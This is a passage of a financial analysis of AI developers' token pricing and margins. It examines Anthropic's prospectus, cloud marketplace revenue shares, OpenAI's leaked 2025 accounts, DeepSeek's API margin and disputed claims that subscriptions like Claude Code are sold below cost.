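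These figures average subscriptions and API sales. The accounts allow a harsher test of API sales, because they separate subscriptions from consumption-based revenue, which customers pay according to use. Consumption-based revenue was $26.3 billion in the first nine months, or 79 percent of the total, according to Sacra. The company's entire compute expense was $18.8 billion. Even if consumption-based revenue had covered all of that expense, including training, research and subscribers' use, $7.5 billion, or 28 percent of it, would have been left over.

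If all of Anthropic's API prices were below serving cost, it could not have produced these accounts, unless the compute expense omits some serving costs. An average can still hide losses on particular models or customers.

### Sales through cloud companies

Some of the serving cost might be missing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers through online marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock. These sales make up 44 percent of revenue in the amended prospectus. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, written in June, before the prospectus was public, describes Anthropic as recording the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. If so, the cloud companies keep part of the revenue in the table.

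That share is not public. The next table shows the lowest possible inference margin, as a percentage of the revenue Anthropic keeps, recalculated for several assumed shares. The calculation assumes that marketplaces brought in 44 percent of revenue in every quarter.

| Share of marketplace sales that cloud companies keep | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 52% | 42% |
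| 20% | 21% | 47% | 36% |
| 30% | 17% | 45% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% | 38% | 25% |

Who pays for the chips behind these sales is also not public. If Anthropic rents them, its compute expense already includes their cost. If the cloud company supplies them and recovers the cost from its share, Anthropic's compute expense leaves out the cost of serving nearly half of its sales. The cloud company's share would then have to cover chips as well as selling, so the lower rows of the table would apply.

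Anthropic's operating result limits how large a share of marketplace sales the cloud companies can keep, because it counts payments to them wherever Anthropic records them. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and non-cash donations, was 15 percent in the third quarter, or about $2.5 billion. The remaining costs apart from compute therefore came to about $4.6 billion. If Anthropic had paid all of that to the cloud companies and no cash to its roughly 5,300 employees, the cloud companies would have kept 61 percent of marketplace sales. The lowest possible inference margin would then be about 20 percent.

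The finding for the first quarter is less certain. By the same method, Anthropic's adjusted result for that quarter was a loss of roughly $600 million, so a marketplace share above 64 percent would eliminate the lowest possible margin. A share that high is unlikely, but the accounts alone don't rule it out.

### Where the 85 percent comes from

Soon after the filing, commentators began to quote a far higher margin of 85 percent, as in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a panel that SemiAnalysis held on October 27, gives an inference margin of 85 percent, a compute margin of 41 percent and an incremental gross margin of nearly 90 percent. 许 presents these as SemiAnalysis's own measures and warns against treating them as interchangeable or as the company's net margin.

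The likely origin is the cost of revenue line in the accounts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the cost of revenue for the tokens Anthropic served to customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent in a year. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so this cost was 15 percent of revenue, leaving 85 percent.

The same two lines also reproduce the incremental margin, which is the share of each additional dollar of revenue left after the additional cost:

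1. A rise of 135 percent to $2.4 billion means that the cost of revenue was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025.
2. Revenue in that half-year was $1.16 billion, so the margin was only about 12 percent.
3. Over the following year, revenue grew by $15.1 billion and the cost of revenue by about $1.4 billion.
4. The additional cost was 9 percent of the additional revenue, which gives an incremental margin of 91 percent.

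Both of SemiAnalysis's figures match Anthropic's cost of revenue. SemiAnalysis used Anthropic's numbers to calculate what it calls "inference margin". The 41 percent figure appears to account for all computing costs, since subtracting Anthropic's total compute expense from its first-half revenue leaves 45 percent of that revenue.

An 85 percent margin means customers paid almost seven times what Anthropic counts as the direct cost of serving them. That margin is higher than SemiAnalysis's spring estimate of more than 70 percent, and nearly double the 44 percent gross margin that PitchBook (2026) inferred for the second quarter from data on computing. If customers had paid an average of $0.99 per million tokens, SemiAnalysis's blended price for Opus 4.7, the serving cost would be about $0.15 per million. The estimate for the hypothetical flagship with 500 billion active parameters was $0.13.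 But subscribers and users of smaller models pay less than $0.99, so the real average cost is probably lower than $0.15.

The 85 percent margin depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between customers and research. If the whole cost of revenue is computing, serving customers accounted for 27 percent of the compute expense in the first half, and the other $6.5 billion went to everything else. (Kahn describes $9.7 billion of research and development spending as computing and infrastructure, but that is more than the total compute expense, so it must include other costs, such as salaries.) Some of the chips probably serve customers by day and run research at night, and the company has to decide how to charge the idle or shared hours. Counting a quarter of the $6.5 billion as serving cost would lower the margin to 75 percent, counting half would lower it to 65 percent, and counting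 all of it gives the 45 percent minimum.

If Anthropic records the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales as a marketing expense, the 85 percent gross margin excludes it. Treating a 30 percent share as a direct cost would reduce the margin to 72 percent. Analysts face the same choice with the revenue that OpenAI passes to Microsoft, and comparing the two companies is fair only if both payments are treated the same way.

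Anthropic's accounts imply an inference margin of between 45 and 85 percent for the first half of 2026, before deducting the cloud companies' share. Even at the low end, Anthropic's average price was well above its serving cost.

### Why the third quarter was worse

Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose 47 percent and compute expense rose 77 percent. Revenue per dollar of compute, a ratio that Anthropic highlights, fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss.

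Anthropic gives two main causes for the loss. The first, $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, is more than three times the operating loss and unrelated to the cost of serving tokens. The second is $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts.

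Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium, but the accounts show how large it would have to be to explain the fall in the ratio:

1. At the second quarter's ratio of 2.08, third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have needed a compute expense of about $8.2 billion.
2. The actual expense was $9.9 billion, or $1.7 billion more.
3. If the $5.0 billion included that $1.7 billion as a premium, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts.
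4. Short-term computing would then have been about 52 percent more expensive.

A premium of that size is plausible. Jarvislabs rents out an H100 on demand for $3.49 an hour, about 49 percent more than the $2.35 that a one-year contract cost in March. The calculation assumes that Anthropic bought no short-term computing in the second quarter, which is doubtful. Without the $5.0 billion, the third quarter's compute expense was $4.9 billion, less than the second quarter's total, so either some of the earlier spending was also short-term or the long-term bill fell.

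Some of the short-term computing may have come from SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites one agreement in SpaceX's prospectus at $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter. That agreement runs until May 2029 but allows cancellation, so it is unclear whether Anthropic counts it as a short-term commitment.

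Lower prices explain less of the fall in margin. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that cheaper new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise the lowest possible third-quarter margin from 42 to 44 percent, recovering two of the ten points lost.

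Anthropic may have used much of the additional computing to train models, so the fall in the ratio doesn't show that serving customers became less profitable.

### Do costs rise with scale?

Jason Bloomberg, a technology columnist, is more pessimistic about Anthropic's future. In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), he argues that the prospectus lists 88 risk factors but misses diseconomies of scale, where the average cost per unit rises as a company grows. Software companies avoid this because an additional copy costs almost nothing. Cloud companies have to buy hardware, but they made it cheaper per unit by deploying enormous numbers of ordinary servers. Bloomberg thinks AI companies probably won't benefit in the same way, even though they too run software in huge data centres.

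A proper test would compare the cost per token at different volumes, but Anthropic publishes neither its cost per token nor its token volumes. The nearest substitute is compute expense per dollar of revenue. This was $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025, and the growth rates and nine-month totals in the accounts imply about $1.76 in the second quarter and $1.48 in the third. In the first three quarters of 2026 it was $0.72, $0.48 and $0.58. Compute expense per dollar of revenue fell by more than three quarters while revenue grew 45-fold.

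That trend is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's argument, though revenue can also outgrow computing when customers move to more expensive models, even if a token costs as much as before. Customers did move from Sonnet to Opus models in early 2026, but Anthropic had cut Opus prices by two thirds a few months earlier, which has the opposite effect. 许 reports another measure from the SemiAnalysis panel, inference revenue per megawatt of power, which rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. This measure also mixes prices with efficiency.

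The latest quarter fits Bloomberg's claim better. Computing costs rose by 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

Larger batches and steadier demand make tokens cheaper, but an operator needs only a fraction of a large provider's traffic to fill its batches. Growth beyond that point no longer makes the hardware more efficient. A company that grows faster than it planned also has to compete for scarce chips, so the last ones it rents are the most expensive. This would be a diseconomy of scale, but it should fade as new capacity opens, because it comes from a chip shortage and short contracts. Anthropic expects to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity from Anthropic Direct, its plan to lease dedicated data centres and chips. One bad quarter after a year and a half of improvement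 is weak evidence for Bloomberg's case, which would be much stronger if the compute expense per dollar kept rising after that capacity arrived.

### Paying for capacity ahead of demand

The cheaper, long-term contracts carry a different risk. The November 2 amendment puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. According to Sacra, about $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion within 12 months of September 30, 2026, and most of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

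If that $69.8 billion all became compute expense, it would be 77 percent more than the third quarter's annualized compute expense. Anthropic would then need about $120 billion of revenue to keep earning $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute expense. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. The comparison is rough because Anthropic is starting to lease chips directly, which changes when their cost appears in its accounts.

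Customers have promised much less. On September 30, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than one quarter's sales. Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. To change this, Anthropic offers lower token prices to companies that sign non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend over several years.

Participants in the SemiAnalysis panel were less worried. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros, who leads the firm's data centre research, argued that the commitments, then reported at $500 billion to $600 billion, were small for the amount of capacity under contract. He added that Anthropic had committed to only 90 days on some of its agreements and could cancel them almost at will.

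The third quarter's accounts support part of his argument. If customers had bought 42 percent less that quarter and Anthropic had been unable to cut any computing, revenue would only just have matched the compute expense. But about half of that expense was for short-term computing, which is the most expensive kind and the easiest to give up. A company that covers its busiest months this way pays more for each token but doesn't have to find work for the chips later. As Anthropic replaces short-term computing with long leases, its average cost should fall, but a drop in demand would hurt it more.

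### What the accounts leave out

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI companies' disclosures, identify two gaps in the prospectus. The first concerns the cloud companies that finance Anthropic, sell its models, and supply its computing. The prospectus omits Anthropic's payments to each company and its sales through each one's marketplace. Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing from them, although the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends.

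The contracts would show who pays for the chips behind marketplace sales, and might show whether Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own stakes in Anthropic, charge it a normal market price for computing. If an investor supplied computing below its own cost, Anthropic could report a healthy margin while the investor paid part of the cost of its tokens. Nothing in the accounts suggests this, but outsiders can't rule it out without the contracts.

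The second gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens it processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, or how much of its contracted computing capacity has been delivered or is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with oil and gas, where the SEC requires producers to report their output, the average price they received and the average cost of producing a barrel.

If the missing token volume were known, dividing the cost of revenue by it would give an average serving cost per token. That average would combine large models with small ones and cached input with output, so a figure for each model and type of token would be far more useful. The share of capacity in use, which is also missing, would show whether a low margin came from low prices or idle chips, and whether Anthropic had enough idle chips to gain from cutting its prices.

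Strauss and O'Reilly also ask for a common definition of a token, because the same text can produce different token counts across companies and across models from one company. Opus 4.7 splits the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens than Opus 4.6, so its cost per token would be up to 26 percent lower even if the computing for that text stayed the same. Investors would therefore need costs based on a fixed unit of text to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, or with itself a year earlier.

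## What the accounts of OpenAI and Chinese developers show

Like Anthropic, OpenAI earns money from API customers and subscribers, but it also serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Its 2025 margin can differ by more than 30 percentage points depending on how it accounts for these free users.

OpenAI's accounts became public through a leak. The company filed a prospectus confidentially on June 8, 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. A week later, Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gave the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Zitron has long argued that generative AI is a bubble.

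| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, so its prices as a whole were far below full cost. Research and development alone cost more than its revenue. But the cost of revenue, which OpenAI counts as the direct cost of delivering its products, was only 57 cents per dollar of revenue. This gave it a gross margin of 43 percent, up from 28 percent in 2024.

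The press also reported a net loss of $38.5 billion. The loss was $60.35 billion before OpenAI assigned part of it to other shareholders, and $41.55 billion of that came from revaluing investors' rights and warrants in the year that OpenAI became a for-profit company. As with Anthropic's convertible notes, this revaluation used no cash and has no bearing on the price of tokens.

OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, $17.2 billion in 2025, more than OpenAI's revenue that year. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 percent of its research and development spending went to Microsoft.

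### Three margins for the same year

Other reports give different margins for the same company and year. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives an adjusted gross margin of 33 percent, below OpenAI's target of 46 percent. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) describes OpenAI's internal compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. It had reached 70 percent by October 2025, twice its level in January 2024.

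| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Costs it subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin in the audited accounts | 28% | 43% | Whatever OpenAI books as cost of revenue |
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% | 33% | Apparently computing for all users, paying and free |
| Compute margin | 52% at year end | 70% in October | Computing for paying users |

The audited margin rose by 15 points in 2025, while the adjusted margin fell by seven points. According to The Decoder, the adjusted margin fell because demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations and it had to buy more expensive computing at short notice. This may explain the fall in the adjusted margin, but it can't explain why the audited margin rose.

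Two large costs probably account for most of the difference. One is the computing that free users consume. The other is the share of revenue that OpenAI hands to Microsoft, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about 20 percent, though neither company has confirmed the rate. At that rate, Microsoft's share for 2025 comes to about $2.6 billion. Adding it to the computing costs that Sevilla and colleagues estimate, $8.8 billion for all users and $4.5 billion for paying users alone, gives four possible margins:

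| What counts as direct cost | Direct cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Computing for paying users, and Microsoft's share | $7.1 billion | 46% |
| Computing for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Computing for all users, and Microsoft's share | $11.4 billion | 13% |

The operating loss is the same in every row because booking free users' computing as marketing instead of cost of revenue raises both OpenAI's gross margin and its marketing expense.

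The choice also affects how the margin changes over time. If free use had been 50 percent larger in 2025 and nothing else had changed, the margin in the third row would have been 16 percent instead of 33, while the margin in the first row would still have been 66. API prices and the cost of producing each token would have been the same. A fall in a margin that includes free use is therefore poor evidence that a company has started selling API tokens too cheaply.

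### Where OpenAI books its free users

The audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, is closest to the second row of the table. This suggests that OpenAI counts Microsoft's share and the computing for paying users as cost of revenue, and records most of the computing for free users elsewhere.

Several figures support this reading. Sacra puts OpenAI's total inference costs in 2025 at $8.4 billion, below the $8.8 billion in the calculation. Either figure exceeds the cost of revenue, so at least $0.9 billion of inference must be booked in another line. If the cost of revenue also includes Microsoft's share, the amount booked elsewhere is at least $3.5 billion.

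OpenAI may record the cost of free use under sales and marketing, which grew fivefold in a year. Sevilla and colleagues noticed that one press report put 2024 marketing spending at about $300 million and another at apparently more than $1 billion. They inferred that the higher figure included computing for free users, which they see as OpenAI's main form of advertising. The audited figure for 2024, $1.11 billion, fits the higher report. If ordinary marketing had grown from $300 million in line with revenue, it would have cost about $1 billion in 2025. That would leave about $4.7 billion of the year's sales and marketing expense, which is close to the estimated cost of free use.

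Only $527 million of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft fell under sales and marketing. If that line includes more than $4 billion of computing for free users, other suppliers must have provided nearly all of it. OpenAI did buy computing from other companies, but it would be surprising if its free service ran largely outside Microsoft's cloud in 2025. Some of the cost may instead be in research and development, which included $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft.

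The cost of serving free users is also uncertain. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) estimates it at about $2.9 billion and includes it in calculating the 33 percent margin. If the total cost was $8.8 billion, serving paying users would have cost $5.9 billion, and the margin on them would be 55 percent rather than 66.

Free use is also becoming harder to classify as marketing, because OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT. Once an advertiser pays to reach a free user, the computing used to answer that user is a direct cost of the advertising business. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, which would cover less than a quarter of what free use cost in 2025.

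### Zitron's claims and the leaked accounts

Zitron has repeatedly argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* quotes him writing in October 2024 that OpenAI priced its API at a loss, and saying in a later podcast that inference alone cost two or three times OpenAI's revenue. Obsolete argues that the leaked accounts refute him, because revenue was well above the cost of revenue in both years.

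Obsolete is right that OpenAI's customers paid more in 2025 than it cost to serve all users, paying or not. Inference for all of them cost about two thirds of revenue. But Obsolete also concludes that OpenAI earned a 43 percent margin even while serving its free users, which assumes that the cost of revenue includes all the computing for those users. The reported inference totals make that very unlikely. With free use included, the margin falls to 33 percent, or 13 percent after Microsoft's share.

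A harsher test is to count all sales and marketing spending, including advertisements and salespeople's salaries, as a direct cost. That spending and the cost of revenue total $13.23 billion, slightly more than revenue. OpenAI's accounts are therefore weaker evidence than those of Anthropic, whose revenue exceeded its entire compute expense, including research.

Before OpenAI's audited figures appeared, Zitron used leaked data on its spending on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Decoder quotes his conclusion that inference spending there consumed all of OpenAI's revenue. The leaked and audited figures might both be genuine. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it earned, but in its audited accounts it booked over 60 percent of that money as research and development. Researchers also run models, for example to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so a cloud bill that counts this work as inference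 would overstate the cost of serving customers.

OpenAI's audited gross margin of 43 percent could still be too high if Microsoft, which is both a supplier and a shareholder, undercharges it for computing. After subtracting an assumed revenue share of $2.6 billion, Microsoft's part of the cost of revenue is about $3.4 billion, all for computing. If Microsoft charged a third less than the market price, the same computing would have cost OpenAI another $1.7 billion elsewhere, and its margin would have been about 30 percent. Nothing in the leaked figures indicates such a discount.

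### Results for 2026

OpenAI's gross margin was 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, but reports disagree on whether it had risen or fallen. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a rise from 33 percent. 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, calculates the 39 percent from a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion and reports a fall from 42 percent, which is the audited margin for 2025 rounded down. The Decoder's 33 percent may be the adjusted margin for 2025 or the margin for the same quarter a year earlier. If the 39 percent uses the same definition as the audited figure, the margin fell from its 2025 level.

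Even a fall in OpenAI's margin wouldn't show that paying customers had become less profitable, because OpenAI may have moved some of the cost of computing for free users into the cost of revenue, for example when it began to sell advertising. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft can also change the margin even if the price and cost of a token stay the same. According to Sacra, the two companies have renegotiated the agreement so that OpenAI's payments are capped and end after 2030.

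OpenAI expects an adjusted margin of 52 to 67 percent in the coming years. For 2026, it forecasts $30 billion of revenue, according to The Decoder, and $14.1 billion of inference costs, according to Sacra, which would give a margin of 53 percent. The first-quarter margin was well below that.

The results since then cover only revenue and losses. The adjusted operating loss in the table excludes employees' share-based pay. The first-quarter figure follows from the margin of minus 122 percent in The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. The later figures come from CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The last operating loss adds the $2.6 billion of share-based pay that 金融界 reports.

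| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $5.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion | about $13.5 billion |

OpenAI cut the API prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra at the end of July. In the third quarter, its revenue grew by almost half, and its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. 金融界 attributes part of the revenue growth to API demand for recent models, including image models.

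Costs before share-based pay rose by $4.1 billion in the same quarter, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. If the whole increase in costs had come from serving customers, the additional sales would have lost money. But research and development already cost $8.6 billion in the first quarter, compared with a cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, and it may account for much of the increase. Without a third-quarter figure for cost of revenue, it is unclear whether the price cut was profitable.

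### OpenAI's API within the average

None of these margins is for the API alone. The compute margin comes closest, since it leaves out free users, but it averages API customers with subscribers. 张 puts consumer subscriptions at about 60 percent of revenue in early 2026.

Computing for paying users in 2025 cost an average of about 34 cents per dollar of revenue, so API sales were below serving cost only if API customers used about three times as much computing per dollar as paying users in general. If the API brought in a quarter of revenue, for example, it would have had to use nearly three quarters of paying users' computing. That is possible in principle, because a subscriber who pays $20 a month and rarely opens ChatGPT costs almost nothing to serve. But heavy subscribers pay less per token than the API price, which makes it less likely that the API used such a large share.

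The 2025 accounts are not enough to determine whether a particular model sells at a loss, and they predate the 2026 price cuts. An 80 percent cut could have turned one model's wide margin into a loss while barely changing the average margin across models.

Comparisons with Anthropic need one more adjustment, because Anthropic's revenue includes the share that cloud partners keep, while OpenAI, according to Sacra, counts only its own part of some partner sales. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for tokens, the cloud company keeps $30, and the computing costs $20. If the developer records $100 of revenue and counts the $30 as a marketing expense, its gross margin is 80 percent. If it records $70, its margin is 71 percent, even though the price, the cost and the developer's profit are the same.

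### DeepSeek's accounts beside OpenAI's

DeepSeek's leaked results for January to July 2026 separate the API from everything else, so they are better evidence on API prices than OpenAI's. They show a similar gap between paid use and the business as a whole.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepSeek, January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on paid use | 66% (all paying users, computing only) | 82.9% (API only, gross margin) |
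| Margin including free use | 33% | 44.6% |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 160% (operating loss) | 151% (net loss) |

Including free use lowers the margin by 33 percentage points at OpenAI and 38 at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's direct costs may include items besides computing. If they do, its API margin would be even higher under OpenAI's definition of compute margin.

The two companies lost about one and a half times their revenue despite their higher margins on paid use. To break even in 2025, OpenAI would have had to charge 2.6 times as much for everything without losing any customers. The cost of revenue and the computing for free users made up less than half of the $34 billion it spent, so most of that increase would have paid for research, staff and marketing.

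## How estimates of a subsidy are built and criticised

OpenAI's accounts leaked in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own in October. Before that, people who believed that AI companies sell tokens below cost had to argue from subscription prices, leaked bills and guesses about serving cost, and their opponents used much the same evidence. The accounts now make it possible to check both sides' methods.

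### The $5,000 subscription

The best-known estimate concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which subscribers can use for a fixed monthly fee. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* relays a Forbes report from early 2026. Part of the estimate came from Cursor, a startup whose code editor competes with Claude Code and also runs on Anthropic's models. According to Cursor's internal analysis, a $200 monthly plan could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025. Someone who had seen analyses of the spending told Forbes that the plan could now use about $5,000. Many readers concluded that Anthropic was losing up to $4,800 a month on a single customer.

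Alderson replied in a blog post that Forbes's sources had probably confused the API price of the tokens with the cost of producing them. Cursor pays roughly the API price for Anthropic's models, so matching the plan would cost Cursor about $5,000 for a very heavy user, while Anthropic pays only for the computing.

The $5,000 figure is believable as an API price. SemiAnalysis's blended price for coding work on Opus 4.7, which had the same list prices as the model of early 2026, was $0.99 per million tokens. At that price, $5,000 buys about 5 billion tokens a month. Alderson cites a user who claimed to use 150 to 200 million tokens a day, which would cost $4,500 to $5,900 over 30 days. Alderson's own calculation is less consistent. It assumes that a tenth of the tokens are output, which gives $400 to $600 a day, or $12,000 to $18,000 a month, about three times the monthly range in the post.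 The $5,000 figure is right only if output is a much smaller share, as it is in SemiAnalysis's data.

Alderson estimated Anthropic's serving cost from what competing hosts charged for large open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 sold for $0.39 per million input tokens and $2.34 per million output tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for $0.45 and $2.25, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On that basis, Alderson put Anthropic's cost at about a tenth of its API price, or $500 a month for the heaviest subscribers.

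Including cached input makes the estimate slightly worse for Anthropic. The host DeepInfra charged $0.07 per million cached tokens on Kimi K2.5, a seventh of Anthropic's $0.50, and cached input makes up nearly half the bill in coding work. With SemiAnalysis's mix of tokens, the hosts' prices are 11 percent of Anthropic's, which raises the estimate from $500 to about $570.

The size of the model matters more. Alderson guessed that Opus 4.6 was about as large as Qwen 3.5 or Kimi K2.5, and that K2.5's trillion parameters were probably near the limit of what a company could serve efficiently. Hosts have since begun selling access to Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large. If Opus 4.6 were as large as K3, the hosting price would imply a cost of up to 17 percent of the API price. The table shows how much depends on this percentage.

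| Serving cost as a share of API price | Cost of a subscriber who uses $5,000 at API prices | Cost of a developer who uses $180 | Monthly use, at API prices, at which a $200 plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the original claim) | $5,000 | $180 | $200 |
| 50% | $2,500 | $90 | $400 |
| 30% | $1,500 | $54 | $667 |
| 17% (if as large as Kimi K3) | $850 | $31 | $1,176 |
| 10% (Alderson's estimate) | $500 | $18 | $2,000 |

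Alderson's figure of $180 a month for the average Claude Code developer is based on Anthropic's statement that average use is about $6 a day at API prices and that 90 percent of developers stay below $12. Tabbara, who writes for the software company Upbound, gives similar numbers for one large company, where use came to $150 to $250 a month for the average engineer and $500 to $2,000 for the heaviest users. Subscribers to the $200 plan probably use more than the average developer, since light users have little reason to buy it.

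### When a flat plan loses money

A plan loses money when its subscribers' average use, valued at API prices, exceeds the fee divided by the cost share in the first column. The heaviest users matter only because they raise that average. Suppose 100 people pay $200 each and five of them use $5,000 worth of tokens each. Five percent is a cautious assumption, because Anthropic said its weekly limits would affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

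- If serving costs 10 percent of the API price, the five heavy users cost $2,500. The plan covers its serving cost as long as the other 95 use less than about $1,840 each on average.
- At 30 percent, the five cost $7,500, and the others can use only about $440 each.
- At 100 percent, the five cost $25,000, more than all 100 people pay.

Anthropic's accounts limit how large the loss on subscriptions could have been. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, puts usage-based sales at about 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves roughly $3.3 billion for subscriptions. If the average subscriber had used $25 of computing for every dollar paid, as the $5,000 claim implies for the heaviest users, subscriptions would have required $81 billion of computing. Anthropic's entire compute expense was $8.9 billion. Even if all of that had gone to subscribers, with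 none for training or API customers, Anthropic would have spent at most about $550 on computing per $200 of subscription fees. If the $2.4 billion that Anthropic booked as cost of revenue includes the full cost of serving subscribers, the limit falls to $147, less than the fee. These limits are averages over all plans, so Anthropic could still have lost money on the $200 plan and offset the loss with lightly used $20 plans.

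Valuing use at API prices also makes the apparent subsidy depend on the price list. In autumn 2025, Zitron's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cited a subscriber on a $200 plan whose use in one month was worth $51,291 at API prices. A few weeks later Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds. If the subscriber had used only Opus, the same computing would then have been valued at about $17,100.

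The API price is a better measure of what a subscriber costs Anthropic when its chips are fully used. If the subscriber's requests take capacity that an API customer would have bought at list price, Anthropic loses that revenue, and the $5,000 is close to the subscriber's actual cost. This was a realistic possibility in 2026, when Anthropic was buying expensive computing at short notice. But in that case the $5,000 is revenue lost from a profitable sale, so it can't also be evidence that API prices are below cost.

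Anthropic has since moved some of the heaviest use out of its flat plans. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* explains that business seats used to cost $40 or $200 a month, which worked only if most people used a small fraction of what they had paid for. That assumption stopped holding once customers ran agents and automated scripts. A technical user's seat now costs $20 a month, and Anthropic bills the tokens separately. According to Zed, which makes a code editor, a similar change applies to individual subscribers from June 15, 2026. Their use through outside tools draws on a monthly credit equal to the plan's price ($20, $100 or $200), and any further use is billed at the standard API rate.

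These changes might mean that the heaviest users cost more to serve than they paid, or that Anthropic could earn more from the same chips elsewhere. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, leans towards the second explanation and argues that the coding agents have become useful enough for businesses to pay API prices.

### Leaked cloud bills

Zitron's 2025 article compared Anthropic's revenue with its payments to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Sources familiar with the billing told him that Anthropic spent $1.36 billion on AWS in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Anthropic didn't publish its revenue at the time, so he estimated each month's sales by dividing the annualised revenue reported in the press by 12. His total for the nine months was $2.55 billion. By this measure, Anthropic spent 104 percent of its revenue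 on AWS alone.

His revenue estimates for the second quarter of 2025 add up to $787 million, exactly the figure The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later reported from company documents. He was also right to suspect that Anthropic had large bills elsewhere. His AWS figures total $1.44 billion for the first half of 2025, while the accounts imply a total compute expense of about $2.3 billion, twice the revenue.

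But the bills cover everything Anthropic bought from Amazon, including the computing it used to train models. Zitron himself attributes the jumps in May and September partly to training runs for new models. In its prospectus, Anthropic counted only about $1.0 billion of the $2.3 billion as the cost of serving customers, which gives the 12 percent margin for that half-year. If it had assigned an eighth of the remaining computing to customers as well, it would have had no margin.

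Zitron also concluded that Anthropic's costs rise in step with its revenue, but his own table only weakly supports this. The monthly AWS bill grew by a factor of 2.75, from $189 million in January 2025 to $519 million in September, while his estimate of monthly revenue grew at least sevenfold. As a share of monthly revenue, the bill fell from more than 200 percent to 89 percent.

### The discounted quarter

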